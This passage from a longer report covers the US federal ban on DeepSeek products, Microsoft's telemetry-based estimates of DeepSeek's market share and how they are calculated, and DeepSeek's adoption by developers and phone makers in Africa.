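The ban on "use" is the hardest part to interpret. If a consultant drafts a report for the Department of Agriculture with the DeepSeek app, she has plainly used it to perform the contract. It is less clear whether the ban applies if her company's accounts office uses software built on a DeepSeek model for every customer, including the department. The National Law Review complained that contractors under the Acronis order could only "speculate" about what counts as prohibited use until the officials who write the rules explain it. The DeepSeek order has the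 same problem, along with the uncertainty about third-party products.

The National Law Review advised contractors to find out whether an order applies to any of their work and then make a reasonable inquiry into what they sell and use. Most companies could rule out the Acronis order at the first step because few work for intelligence agencies. Far more companies work for civilian agencies, and the many that buy AI tools without knowing which model is inside will have to ask their suppliers.

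DHS also appears to have merged FAR 52.204-30 into a broader clause on security prohibitions when it revised its contract rules, so the clause may have a new number. A contractor that searches its newer contracts only for the old number could miss the duty.

### China's reply and private use

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, told reporters that Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security and politicizing technology and trade issues". China's ambassador had used nearly the same phrase about Australia's ban in March 2025. Mao added that China would "resolutely safeguard" its companies' rights and interests, but the reports mention no specific countermeasure. Neither the published notice nor TechCrunch's story included a statement from DeepSeek.

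The order does not prohibit private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Americans can install the app, pay for the API or download the weights, and American companies can host the models and sell access to private customers, as NVIDIA and others do. Federal employees can use the app at home on their own phones, though entering government information could break other rules.

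By early December 2026, the department did not appear to have defined the third-party clause or published a list of affected products. No general federal ban on private use had followed. Hawley's bill, which would have come closest to one, had not become law.

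## Microsoft's figures on where DeepSeek is used

If Microsoft's estimates are right, few people use DeepSeek in most of the countries whose governments restricted it. The estimates come from *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, a 17-page report Microsoft published in January 2026. Most of the report concerns how many people use AI of any kind, and only about two pages deal with DeepSeek.

Microsoft uses two measures that are easy to confuse. AI diffusion is the share of a country's working-age people who used a generative AI product in a given period. DeepSeek market share is DeepSeek's share of AI assistant use in that country. If almost nobody in a country uses AI, DeepSeek can have half the market there and still have very few users.

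### The January 2026 figures

Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. The figure was 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South.

Microsoft gave DeepSeek's exact market share for only four countries: 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. A map groups other countries into five-point bands, from 5% or less to more than 25%, or marks them as having insufficient data. Microsoft named Iran among DeepSeek's strongest markets but did not state its share. It found very little use of DeepSeek in Israel and South Korea, where it said established alternatives already met people's needs.

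Microsoft gives no exact figure for any African country. Cloud Wars, a business technology site, reads Microsoft's results as showing that DeepSeek has a share of 11% to 20% across large parts of the continent. Microsoft also estimated that DeepSeek use in Africa was "2 to 4× higher than in other regions", but didn't say which regions it meant or whether it was comparing market share or users. If it was comparing market share, it must have left out China, where DeepSeek's share is 89%, because no African share could be twice that.

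### From Windows telemetry to AI diffusion

*Measuring AI Diffusion*, by Misra, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab (2025), explains how Microsoft estimates diffusion. An imaginary country helps to show the steps.

The researchers start with telemetry, mainly from Windows computers and tablets whose users have agreed to send Microsoft diagnostic data. They can identify visits to AI services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek in these anonymised logs. They drop anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month, because people who barely use the computer would pull the AI figures down. They then calculate the percentage of remaining users who visited an AI service. Suppose this figure is 20% in the imaginary country.

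In some places, particularly parts of Europe, most users refuse to send the data. Where the opt-in rate is below the world average, the researchers blend the country's own figure with the global one. If the rate is half the average, the two figures are weighted equally, so a country figure of 40% and a global figure of 20% would produce 30%. The imaginary country has a high opt-in rate, so its figure stays at 20%.

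The researchers then adjust for the many people who have no computer. They divide the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of the computer and tablet market to estimate the total number of devices, including those that run other systems. They divide that total by the working-age population and rescale the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets 0.1 and a country at the 90th percentile gets 1. If the imaginary country gets 0.3, the researchers estimate that 20% × 0.3 = 6% of its working-age people use AI on a computer.

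Finally, the researchers add people who use AI on phones. StatCounter, a web analytics company, estimates how much web traffic in each country comes from phones and how much from computers. If phones account for 1.5 times as much traffic as computers, the researchers assume that 1.5 times as many people use AI on phones, or 9%. Some people use both, so they subtract an overlap of 6% × 9% = 0.54%. The country's AI diffusion is then about 14.5%. The formula is D + rD − rD², where D is the computer figure and r is the ratio of phone traffic to computer traffic.

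More than half of that 14.5% depends on an assumption about phones, because Microsoft did not observe AI use on them. The overlap between computer and phone users is also an assumption. People who use AI on a computer are probably more likely than others to use it on a phone, so the final figure may be slightly too high, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge.

The rescaling can have a larger effect in the poorest countries. If the country with the fewest devices had two for every 100 people, it would get 0.1 rather than 0.02, making the computer part of its estimate five times what the device count implies. The researchers chose this floor because they thought the estimates would otherwise be unrealistically low. They may be right, but part of the result for such a country then reflects their judgement about what is realistic.

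Countries with too little traffic, or with fewer than 2 million people, may get a regional average. Uganda, Ethiopia, Tanzania and five neighbours all have a figure of 6.8% for the second half of 2025. Nigeria and eleven other West African countries all have 9.3%. These averages can give implausible results. For Burundi, one of the world's poorest countries, the regional figure for early 2025 implies that 55% of internet users use AI, compared with 43% in Ireland.

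### No published method for DeepSeek's share

Microsoft has disclosed how it measures AI diffusion but not how it calculates DeepSeek's market share. The January report refers readers to the technical paper, which contains no formula for dividing AI use among assistants. The report gives no sample sizes or margins of error for the DeepSeek figures and does not specify whether a share refers to users, visits or time.

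Microsoft probably calculated DeepSeek's share of the activity recorded in the same telemetry. In the paper's appendix, Misra and colleagues list 19 services, including DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen and two Russian assistants, Alice and GigaChat. The list leaves out Doubao, the assistant from TikTok's owner ByteDance, and Moonshot's Kimi. If Microsoft used this list for the market shares, the 89% for China is DeepSeek's share of a market that excludes one of its main competitors.

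Microsoft also did not publish shares for ChatGPT or any other assistant, so readers cannot check whether the shares in each country add up to 100%. A total well above that would suggest that Microsoft counted people who use several assistants more than once.

### DeepSeek users per 100 people

Multiplying AI diffusion by DeepSeek's market share gives a rough estimate of the share of working-age people who use DeepSeek. In Russia, 8.0% of working-age people used AI in the second half of 2025, and DeepSeek had 43% of the market, so about 3.4% of working-age people used DeepSeek.

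Zimbabwe had a diffusion of 7.6%. Microsoft published no exact DeepSeek share for the country, but Cloud Wars reported 11% to 20% for much of Africa. Applying that range to Zimbabwe gives between 0.8 and 1.5 DeepSeek users per 100 working-age people.

| Country | AI diffusion, second half of 2025 | DeepSeek market share | DeepSeek users per 100 working-age people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.3% | 89% | 14.5 |
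| Belarus | 8.4% | 56% | 4.7 |
| Russia | 8.0% | 43% | 3.4 |
| Cuba | 6.1% | 49% | 3.0 |
| Zimbabwe | 7.6% | 11% to 20% (assumed) | 0.8 to 1.5 |

These results depend on market share meaning the percentage of AI users who use DeepSeek, which Microsoft has not confirmed. If the shares are based on visits or questions instead, they could considerably understate the number of people who sometimes use DeepSeek. For example, if ten people in Harare each sent nine questions to ChatGPT and one to DeepSeek, DeepSeek would have 10% of the questions even though all ten people used it. Such shares could also overstate the number if DeepSeek's users are unusually active.

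The Russian result also depends on a doubtful diffusion figure. Misra and colleagues found that richer countries generally use more AI, with a correlation of 0.83 between countries' rankings by income per person and by AI use. Yet Microsoft puts AI use at 8.0% in Russia and 13.7% in Kazakhstan, which is slightly poorer. Restrictions on American services and missing data may each explain some of the difference. If Russia's true rate were the same as Kazakhstan's, Russia would have 5.9 DeepSeek users per 100 people.

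Even with these doubts, the calculation shows that DeepSeek can have a much larger market share in Zimbabwe than in the United States without reaching a larger part of the population. Diffusion in the United States was 28.3%, so a DeepSeek share of only 5% there would mean 1.4 users per 100 people, close to the top of Zimbabwe's range.

### Whether the North grew "almost twice as fast"

Microsoft said AI use grew "almost twice as fast" in the North as in the South in the second half of 2025. This is accurate in percentage points, since use rose by 1.8 points in the North and 1.0 in the South. But relative to their starting levels of 22.9% and 13.1%, use grew by 7.9% in the North and 7.6% in the South.

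The difference between those rates is too small to be meaningful because Microsoft rounds its figures to a tenth of a point. The South's gain could have been between 0.9 and 1.1 points, or relative growth of roughly 7% to 8%. The two groups grew at about the same rate, and the gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 points mainly because the North was already ahead.

Microsoft made a similar claim in May in *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), writing that the North was growing "more than twice as fast", with gains of 2.8 points against 1.3. This time the North also grew faster in relative terms, by 11.3% against 9.2%. If both had grown by 9.2%, the gap would have reached about 11.6 points. It reached 12.1, so about a third of the widening came from the North's faster relative growth.

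In the second quarter, diffusion reached 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to อินโฟเควสท์'s *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง* (2026), a Thai news report. This reversed the order of relative growth, with the South now slightly faster, although rounding could account for the difference and the gap in diffusion still widened.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap, in points | Relative growth, North | Relative growth, South |
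|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | – | – |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 7.9% | 7.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 11.3% | 9.2% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 4.7% | 5.2% |

The periods differ in length, so growth rates in different rows are not directly comparable. The gap in percentage points still matters, because it reflects how many more people in every 100 use AI in rich countries. But "almost twice as fast" suggests that growth in poorer countries was slowing in late 2025, and Microsoft's figures do not show that.

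### Why DeepSeek can spread while the gap widens

DeepSeek has spread in poorer countries while the gap in AI use between North and South has grown. Both can happen because someone who switches from ChatGPT to DeepSeek raises DeepSeek's market share but not the number of people using AI. Only new AI users in the South can narrow the gap.

New DeepSeek users may also be too few to narrow the gap in AI diffusion between countries. Between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, diffusion rose from 7.6% to 8.5% in Zimbabwe and from 28.3% to 31.3% in the United States. Even if every new AI user in Zimbabwe chose DeepSeek, the gap between the two countries still grew from 20.7 to 22.8 percentage points.

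A free chatbot also requires internet access, which Microsoft puts at 65.7% of the population in the Global South and 90.1% in the Global North. For basic digital skills, the figures are 48.2% and 70.1%.

Misra and colleagues also found that access was a bigger obstacle than lack of interest. Of the 111 countries with enough data for their own estimates, the 15 with the lowest internet access had an average of 9% of working-age people using AI, compared with 17% across all 111. Among people with internet access, however, use was slightly higher in those 15 countries than in the others, at 23% compared with 20%. This result depends on the same assumptions about computers and phones as the rest of the paper, so the small difference may not be real. But it gives little reason to think that people already online in poor countries are uninterested in AI.

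### What the telemetry misses

Windows telemetry is a poor guide to which assistant people use on their phones. Microsoft scales up its estimate of total AI use to account for phones. If it calculated DeepSeek's share from the same telemetry, it also had to assume that people choose the same assistants on phones as on computers.

That assumption is most doubtful in the countries where phones matter most. ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek's prevalence often correlated with its being a default chatbot on phones from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Windows logs would not record those conversations, so DeepSeek's share could be too low. It could also be too high, because although Microsoft's list includes Meta's AI website, Windows logs would miss questions that people put to Meta's assistant in WhatsApp on a phone.

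The researchers also limit the phone adjustment. If a country's ratio of phone to computer traffic is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they replace it with the average. This reduces the effect of bad traffic data but also lowers the estimate for a country where people really do rely on phones that much.

Microsoft's data is scarcest in some of DeepSeek's strongest markets. Misra and colleagues warn that Microsoft has limited telemetry in Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China, and that its estimates there may be incomplete. In January, Microsoft put DeepSeek's share at 89% in China and 43% in Russia without repeating this warning beside the figures. There is more reason to doubt them than figures for countries with plenty of data.

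The figures also leave out many uses of DeepSeek. They count visits to its website, but Microsoft has no obvious way to identify a DeepSeek model inside another company's software, whether that software uses DeepSeek's API or third-party hosting. DeepSeek's market share is therefore best read as an estimate of the popularity of the company's own chatbot, rather than of how widely developers use its models.

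### Downloads, web traffic and searches

Microsoft found that adoption of DeepSeek remained low in North America and Europe, despite the app's early success in app store rankings. DeepSeek overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store within days of its launch in January 2025, and it was still first in the Australian store in early February.

Both can be true, because such rankings mostly reflect recent downloads, and many people try a famous new app and then stop using it. The telemetry supports this explanation. Misra and colleagues found that AI use in the United States stayed at around 25% in the months around DeepSeek's launch, while in China it more than doubled, from 8% to 20%. They attribute the growth in China to DeepSeek. The 20% is a three-month average from mid-2025, so it is not directly comparable with Microsoft's 15.4% for China in the first half of that year,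 which includes data going back to late 2024.

The researchers also compared their estimates of AI use with a World Bank ranking of countries by ChatGPT visits per internet user, which used figures from the web analytics company Semrush. The two sources broadly agreed on several countries with high use, including Singapore, Canada and the United States. They disagreed on small economies such as Brunei and Suriname, which the World Bank put near the top. Misra and colleagues suggest that a few heavy users may have distorted the traffic figures there. This is plausible, since the World Bank counted visits and Microsoft tries to count people.

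Microsoft's researchers also compared their results with Google searches for "ChatGPT" and concluded that the match made the results more credible. They name Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama as countries with exceptionally high search interest. But their table puts AI use at only 12% of internet users in Sri Lanka and 16% in Peru. Both are below the 20% average for most countries, so these two examples count against the match.

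Both comparisons used data on ChatGPT, so neither tests Microsoft's figures for DeepSeek. In the January report, Microsoft did not check its DeepSeek shares against independent data on traffic or downloads. Misra and colleagues suggest adding data from Sensor Tower, which tracks phone apps, and from the web analytics companies Semrush and Similarweb. The phone data would be particularly useful for DeepSeek in Africa, where it could show whether the estimate from Windows computers is roughly right.

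### Microsoft's interests

Microsoft competes with DeepSeek through its own assistant, Copilot, and its large stake in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In 2025 it banned its employees from using DeepSeek. It also offers DeepSeek's models on its cloud, which NowSecure suggested in February 2025 as an alternative to DeepSeek's iPhone app.

The ban is consistent with the cloud service because a model on Microsoft's servers doesn't have to send anything to China. But the arrangement gives Microsoft mixed interests, since DeepSeek's chatbot takes users from Copilot and ChatGPT, while demand for DeepSeek's models can bring Microsoft cloud customers.

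It is hard to tell which way these interests would bias the figures. A company might play down a competitor, but an American company that wants its government's help in selling AI abroad has a reason to emphasise Chinese success. Microsoft described the competition as a race between the United States and China, and wrote that open-source AI could serve as a "geopolitical instrument" for extending Chinese influence. Its emphasis on the divide between North and South also suits its cloud computing business, because the usual remedy is more investment in digital infrastructure.

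Microsoft has published some results unfavorable to the United States or its companies, ranking the country only 24th in AI use and crediting DeepSeek with lowering barriers for millions of people. There is no sign that Microsoft invented or adjusted the DeepSeek shares. The bigger problem is that outsiders cannot check them. The telemetry is proprietary, and without a published method, even someone who had the data could not be sure of reproducing the 43% share for Russia.

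### The later reports of 2026

Microsoft has published two more reports on AI diffusion since January, and neither appears to update the DeepSeek shares. The May report gives a new diffusion figure for each country but no DeepSeek market share. Microsoft released its second-quarter report on 21 September, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), and it covers 147 economies. The Thai report and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) summarise its results, including a rise in world diffusion to 18.8%, without mentioning a DeepSeek share.

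The May report's figures show that AI use did not reliably grow fast in DeepSeek's strongest markets. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, it rose by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, relative to where each started, compared with about 18% across the Global South. But growth in Cuba, where DeepSeek had almost half the market, only matched the Global South average, and in China AI use rose by about 6%.

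These figures cannot show whether DeepSeek gained or lost users. In Russia, the share of working-age people using AI reached 9.5% in the first quarter of 2026. If DeepSeek still had 43% of the market, it had about 4.1 users per 100 working-age people, up from 3.4. If the new users chose other assistants, it may have gained none. The January market shares are for 2025, before DeepSeek released any V4 models.

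## How DeepSeek spread in Africa

Microsoft estimated that in late 2025 DeepSeek had 11% to 14% of the AI assistant market in many African countries, including Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger, according to ClickOrlando.

Those shares do not fit the headline of an October 2025 Bloomberg feature cited by Microsoft, *China's DeepSeek Is Beating Out OpenAI and Google in Africa*. With 14% of the market, DeepSeek could lead only if at least seven rivals split the rest. The headline makes more sense if it is about start-ups choosing a model to build on. *What DeepSeek's Competitive Edge in Africa Means for the AI Race*, a Bloomberg podcast with two of its reporters, describes Huawei and DeepSeek pitching their services to African start-ups.

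The table multiplies these shares by Microsoft's figures for AI use, again assuming that they are shares of users.

| Country | Working-age people who use AI, per 100 | DeepSeek users, per 100 | Users of other assistants, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia | 6.8 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 5.8 to 6.1 |
| Uganda | 6.8 | 0.7 to 1.0 | 5.8 to 6.1 |
| Zimbabwe | 7.6 | 0.8 to 1.1 | 6.5 to 6.8 |
| Niger | 9.3 | 1.0 to 1.3 | 8.0 to 8.3 |

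So about one working-age person in 100 used DeepSeek in each country. The true number could be much higher, because estimates of AI use in Africa vary widely. *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that 97.5% of Kenya's online adults said they had used an AI tool in the past month, while another major report put AI use in the country at 8.7%. Microsoft's figure for late 2025 was 8.1% of working-age people. Microsoft's figure and the 97.5% could both be right only if about one in twelve working-age Kenyans were online, and far more are. The survey probably reached unusually active internet users, and Microsoft probably misses many people who use AI on phones.

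Microsoft's share figures cover DeepSeek's own chatbot, whereas most reporting from Africa is about developers who use the API or the open weights. A cause of one kind of use may have little to do with the other.

### A chatbot without a fee

Microsoft argues that DeepSeek's free service removed the need for a credit card or a paid upgrade. It cites a web article comparing DeepSeek with ChatGPT, not a survey of African users.

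The lack of a fee helps explain why people in Africa use an AI assistant, but it does not fully explain why they would choose DeepSeek over ChatGPT or Gemini, which also have free versions. DeepSeek did have an advantage in January 2025, when its reasoning model was free and OpenAI limited o1 to paying customers. That advantage shrank within weeks, when OpenAI gave free users access to a smaller reasoning model.

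### DeepSeek on Chinese phones

ClickOrlando reported that DeepSeek did well where it was the default chatbot on phones from companies such as Huawei. This would explain that choice better, but the evidence for it in Africa is weak.

Huawei sells few phones in Africa. Tech-ish's *TRANSSION still dominates Africa's smartphone market, but HONOR can't be ignored* gives estimates from the research firm Omdia for the first quarter of 2026. Transsion, the Chinese company behind Tecno, Infinix and itel, had 47% of the market, Samsung 20%, Xiaomi 9% and Honor 7%. All other makers, including Huawei, shared the remaining 17%.

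Huawei connected R1 to its assistant, Xiaoyi, in February 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei, Nubia, Other Chinese Handset Makers Embed DeepSeek Chatbot on Mobile Phones*, but this was on phones running its newest operating system. YugaTech's *Huawei, Honor integrate DeepSeek AI to select devices in China* describes the feature as one for devices in China. Outside China, the assistant is called Celia. An older list on Huawei's website, covering phones from 2020 and before, gives South Africa as the only African country where Celia works.

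Transsion's brands matter much more. Infinix (2025) announced that month that owners of its newer phones could use R1 through its Folax assistant if they switched on a "Deep Thinking Mode". Infinix did not say whose servers would run R1, so users' questions may never reach DeepSeek's own servers.

Gizguide's *TECNO unveils DeepSeek R1 support for devices* (2025) reported that Tecno, Africa's largest phone company, would move its Ella assistant from Google's Gemini to DeepSeek. A year later, Android Central's *How Tecno's partnership with Google Cloud is taking its 'practical AI'* described Ella as working with Gemini, including in Hausa and Swahili, and did not mention DeepSeek. Tecno may have switched back or may use both, so it is unclear whether it made DeepSeek its default.

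Microsoft's Windows data would also miss questions people ask a phone's built-in assistant, so the correlation could instead mean that Chinese phones and DeepSeek are both popular where Chinese companies do a lot of business. Omdia forecasts that African smartphone sales will fall 26% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Africa's smartphone market suffers first decline in three years* (2026). If that happens, preinstalled assistants will reach fewer new buyers.

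### Huawei and the telecom companies

Huawei's larger role is in selling computing power. ADF Magazine's *China's DeepSeek chatbot expansion in Africa raises alarms* (2025) reports that Huawei and High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, offer African customers the open version of R1 as a cheap alternative to ChatGPT. The US military's Africa Command publishes the magazine and has a reason to stress Chinese expansion, but the magazine's account agrees with Bloomberg's.

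Huawei has been building up its presence in Africa for years. The company has pledged more than $400 million for African data centres and 5G laboratories, according to the Social Science Research Council. China also offers training, technical help and sometimes free computing time, according to *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report on allAfrica.

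Ahmet Acar, a former adviser at Amazon's cloud business, says that developers can wait a long time for approval to join some American companies' support programmes, and that Chinese companies make it easier. His comments appear in *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐* (张, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article based partly on New York Times reporting.

This evidence shows that Huawei is trying to sell DeepSeek in Africa, but not how many customers have bought it. There is even less evidence about telecom companies. Microsoft writes that Chinese companies promoted DeepSeek through "integration with telecom services", but it names no operator and cites only the Bloomberg feature.

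### What developers save

Developers most often cite price as their reason for using DeepSeek. ADF Magazine says DeepSeek charges about 94% less than ChatGPT, which is close to the price gap between R1 and o1 in January 2025. The Chinese-language state newspaper 环球时报 reports a smaller saving of 78% at an unnamed start-up, which paid $2,700 a month to train a customised model with DeepSeek and would have spent about $12,500 with American technology. Lawfare also attributes African researchers' growing use of DeepSeek to its price.

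Computing power is scarce as well as expensive. Michael Michie runs EverseTech, a Kenyan company that builds AI systems and local computing capacity. He told Xinhua, China's state news agency, that most of his clients choose Chinese models because they cost less and need fewer of the specialised chips that Kenya lacks. The agency's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026) quotes him as saying that Chinese models now match the best ones. American government testers put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models, but a company that needs to extract names and dates from scanned documents may not notice the difference.

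Companies also use both Chinese and Western models. Curacel, a Nigerian company that processes insurance claims, uses a Chinese model for repetitive work such as sorting documents. The model is GLM, made by Zhipu AI rather than DeepSeek. allAfrica reports that Curacel keeps Western models for complex or sensitive tasks.

Human Progress' *China's AI is surging across Africa* quotes the New York Times as reporting that thousands of African developers turned to Chinese models within a year, but this does not show how many chose DeepSeek.

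### Models for African languages

Quansah (2025) argued in *DeepSeek R1*, an early analysis for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that developers could adapt the model to Swahili, Hausa or Amharic. In Xinhua's article, Kenyan technology expert Mbugua Njihia explains that developers do this by downloading an open model and training it further on a fairly small set of local texts, which is far cheaper than building one from scratch.

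The method works, but the best-documented African example uses Alibaba's Qwen rather than DeepSeek. Sunflower, a Ugandan system, gives farmers weather forecasts and advice in more than 30 local languages. Its developer, Ernest Mwebaze, tested Chinese and American models and chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customise, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026).

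The size of DeepSeek's models may be part of the reason developers choose others. Its current Flash model is far too big for a laptop, and retraining it takes more memory than running it. Alibaba publishes Qwen in many sizes, some small enough for an ordinary computer. Developers have published more than 150,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, according to *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026).

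Sunflower's developer has since used Google's open model Gemma for newer work. Munga, also writing for Carnegie, says this is because Gemma's smaller versions need less computing power, fit on phones and can learn speech, which matters where many people cannot read. The allAfrica article gives a different reason, that Sunflower had produced answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions. Both reasons could be true. In either case, Mwebaze changed supplier when another model suited him better, which fits Munga's conclusion that African developers are "choosing what China offers", and not China itself.

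### Companies that use DeepSeek

JibuDocs is a Kenyan tool that turns paper legal records into a searchable database. Its co-founder, Sentai Simons, told Xinhua that his team uses both DeepSeek and Qwen, but Xinhua's article does not specify which one runs JibuDocs. He customised the model with about a million legal files and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance. He estimates that using Anthropic's Claude would have cost more than $1 million, and said he would not have a business at that price.

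His estimate for Claude may be too high. At $15 per million input tokens, the price of o1 in January 2025, $1 million would buy about 67 billion tokens, or 67,000 tokens (about 50,000 words) for each file. JibuDocs would spend that much only if its files were very long or it processed each one many times. But a company that searches the same archive every day does process the same text repeatedly, and if it runs its own copy of a model, it pays for the computer rather than for each query.

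张 gives the system's size as about 140 gigabytes. That would match a 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, such as the largest model DeepSeek distilled from R1. Alibaba also makes models of about that size, and the figure may include the documents. Neither 张 nor Xinhua reports where the system runs.

Qhala, a Kenyan technology company, began experimenting with DeepSeek's models in the second half of 2024, before DeepSeek was widely known, and put more systems into regular use after R1 came out. Its chief executive, Shikoh Gitau, told Xinhua that DeepSeek's research papers also made her team rethink how many resources it takes to build a capable model. Qhala wants to use DeepSeek to help develop cheap models for African languages. Xinhua gives no costs and does not describe what the existing systems do.

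In Lagos, EqualyzAI has connected DeepSeek's model to products that work in African languages, including AfroSLM 1.0, according to the Chinese state newspaper 环球时报. Toyin, the founder of a small AI studio in Abuja called Corefield, told the newspaper that AfroSLM translated conversations about finance in a Nigerian setting better than Google's product did. This is weak evidence, since it is one user's trial reported by a state newspaper. Toyin is also trying to build a Nigerian education system with DeepSeek.

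Evidence of public bodies using DeepSeek is limited to plans. 张 reports plans to use its technology against telecom fraud in some projects in Kenya, but does not name an agency or give a budget.

### What worries people in Africa

James Ong'ang'a, who runs the Kenyan education company LoHo Learning, avoids DeepSeek because the Chinese government could access users' data. According to ADF Magazine, he told Bloomberg that Western open models running on pupils' own devices were safer for children.

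His objection is sound for the DeepSeek app and API, but much less so for a small DeepSeek model running on a pupil's own tablet. Lawrence Nderu, a computing researcher at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, told China Daily (2026) that one advantage of Chinese open models is that African teams can host them locally. According to allAfrica, local hosting lets banks keep identity documents and financial records on their own servers.

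ADF Magazine does not clearly separate Huawei's offer of the open version of R1 from DeepSeek's own service, which it warns stores chats on servers open to the Chinese government. An African or European host might remove that concern, but Huawei does not, because it is also a Chinese company with the same legal duties. Some critics also fear that Huawei, which has supplied surveillance systems to African cities, could help authoritarian African leaders spy on citizens.

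Censorship can likewise come from more than one source. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that Sunflower, a Ugandan adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen, also favors Uganda's government in its answers. When asked why members of parliament earn so much, it answered that their pay reflects how hard they work. Qwen itself acknowledges that the salaries are controversial, so the flattering answer probably came from the Ugandan adaptation or its training texts. A developer who adapts R1 could add the same kind of bias to DeepSeek's own.

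The complaint about language applies to almost every large model. Most African languages barely appear in training text, so developers must collect more data and do further work before a model handles them well. EqualyzAI's and Qhala's projects suggest that DeepSeek needs this work too. Neither Xinhua nor 环球时报 reports a systematic test of DeepSeek in Swahili, Hausa or Luganda.

Sidney Essendi, an AI strategist in Kenya, wrote that without investment his country "risks becoming AI-dependent instead of AI-driven". ADF Magazine adds that foreign providers can interrupt a service for their own reasons.

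American services create much the same dependence. A company in Lagos that builds on Claude sends its text abroad, pays a foreign supplier and can lose access if that supplier changes its terms. The American government can also cut off the supply of hardware. Quansah pointed out that an American rule issued in January 2025 would have limited exports of advanced chips to more than 120 countries, many of them African. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but African governments had no say in either decision.

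Some African developers told 张 that using an American model is like renting a house, while using a Chinese one is more like owning a home. The comparison fits downloaded weights but not the DeepSeek app or API, whose users still depend on DeepSeek. Downloaded models also need hardware to run on, and allAfrica argues that dependence then shifts to the suppliers of chips and cloud services. A company that chose DeepSeek's weights for independence may still rely on China if its supplier is Huawei.

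### What African governments have done

African governments have mostly tried to keep both Chinese and American technology available. John Tanui, the senior civil servant in Kenya's information ministry, said African countries want to use the strengths of both, according to 张. The Kenyan government already gets computing from a data centre that Huawei built with a Chinese loan at Konza, a planned technology city outside Nairobi.

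Kenya was also one of 29 founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026. Michie, whose clients prefer Chinese models, recently became Kenya's "responsible AI governor" and told Xinhua that he hopes China will help more with computing capacity. His business experience is useful for the job, but it also gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

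Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that Nkundwe Mwasaga, who heads the Tanzanian government's ICT Commission, is developing a national AI model that local start-ups can build on either Chinese or American models. *Kenya researchers push African ownership of Chinese AI models* (Njaaga, 2026) reports that Kenyan researchers have urged African governments to do something similar with Chinese open models. At a meeting in Geneva, Semafor's reporter also got the impression that officials from many countries were wary of Chinese models with undisclosed training data and a pro-Beijing slant, though this was not specific to Africa.

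There is little sign that any African country has restricted DeepSeek as Australia has or brought a case like the one in Berlin. Neither ADF Magazine in November 2025 nor allAfrica in August 2026 reported an African ban on DeepSeek, though ADF Magazine had good reason to mention one. This is weak evidence, because a regulator could have written to DeepSeek privately or issued a local warning that both publications missed.

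Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa all have privacy laws that set conditions for sending personal data abroad, so their regulators could ask DeepSeek much the same questions as Germany and South Korea did. Enforcement would be harder, and DeepSeek would probably give an order from Kenya even less weight than it gave the German request. But it did make the specific changes that South Korea wanted, and an African regulator could reasonably start by asking for the same ones.

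## China and countries that American assistants do not serve

OpenAI's June 2026 list, *ChatGPT Supported Countries*, does not include China, Belarus, Cuba, Russia, Iran or Syria. According to Microsoft estimates reported by ClickOrlando, DeepSeek's market share in these six countries in late 2025 ranged from 23% in Syria and about 25% in Iran to 89% in China. In many African countries it was 11% to 14%. OpenAI offers ChatGPT in all 54 African countries, so people in Ethiopia or Zimbabwe who use DeepSeek could use ChatGPT instead.

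This fits Microsoft's explanation that DeepSeek does well where American services face restrictions. But ChatGPT is unavailable in all six countries, so that cannot explain why DeepSeek's share in Belarus (56%) is more than twice its share in Syria.

### How American assistants come to be missing

OpenAI tells developers that it supports its API only in the countries it lists. It does not publish a list of excluded countries or give reasons for excluding them. On a help page updated in December 2026, *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, the company warns that people who connect from unsupported countries may lose their accounts. It also blocks customers who use a payment method from an unsupported country. A student in Minsk could use a VPN to make her connection appear to come from another country, but she could not pay with a Belarusian card.

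Anthropic, the maker of Claude, also requires a phone number from a supported location, according to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) attributes the company's regional restrictions to "legal, regulatory, and security risks." It says China can compel companies to share data and cooperate with its intelligence services, the same security argument that Western governments make against DeepSeek.

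Google omits the same six countries from its list for developers who use its Gemini models, though it suggests that developers in unlisted places try its business cloud service. The list does not cover the consumer Gemini app.

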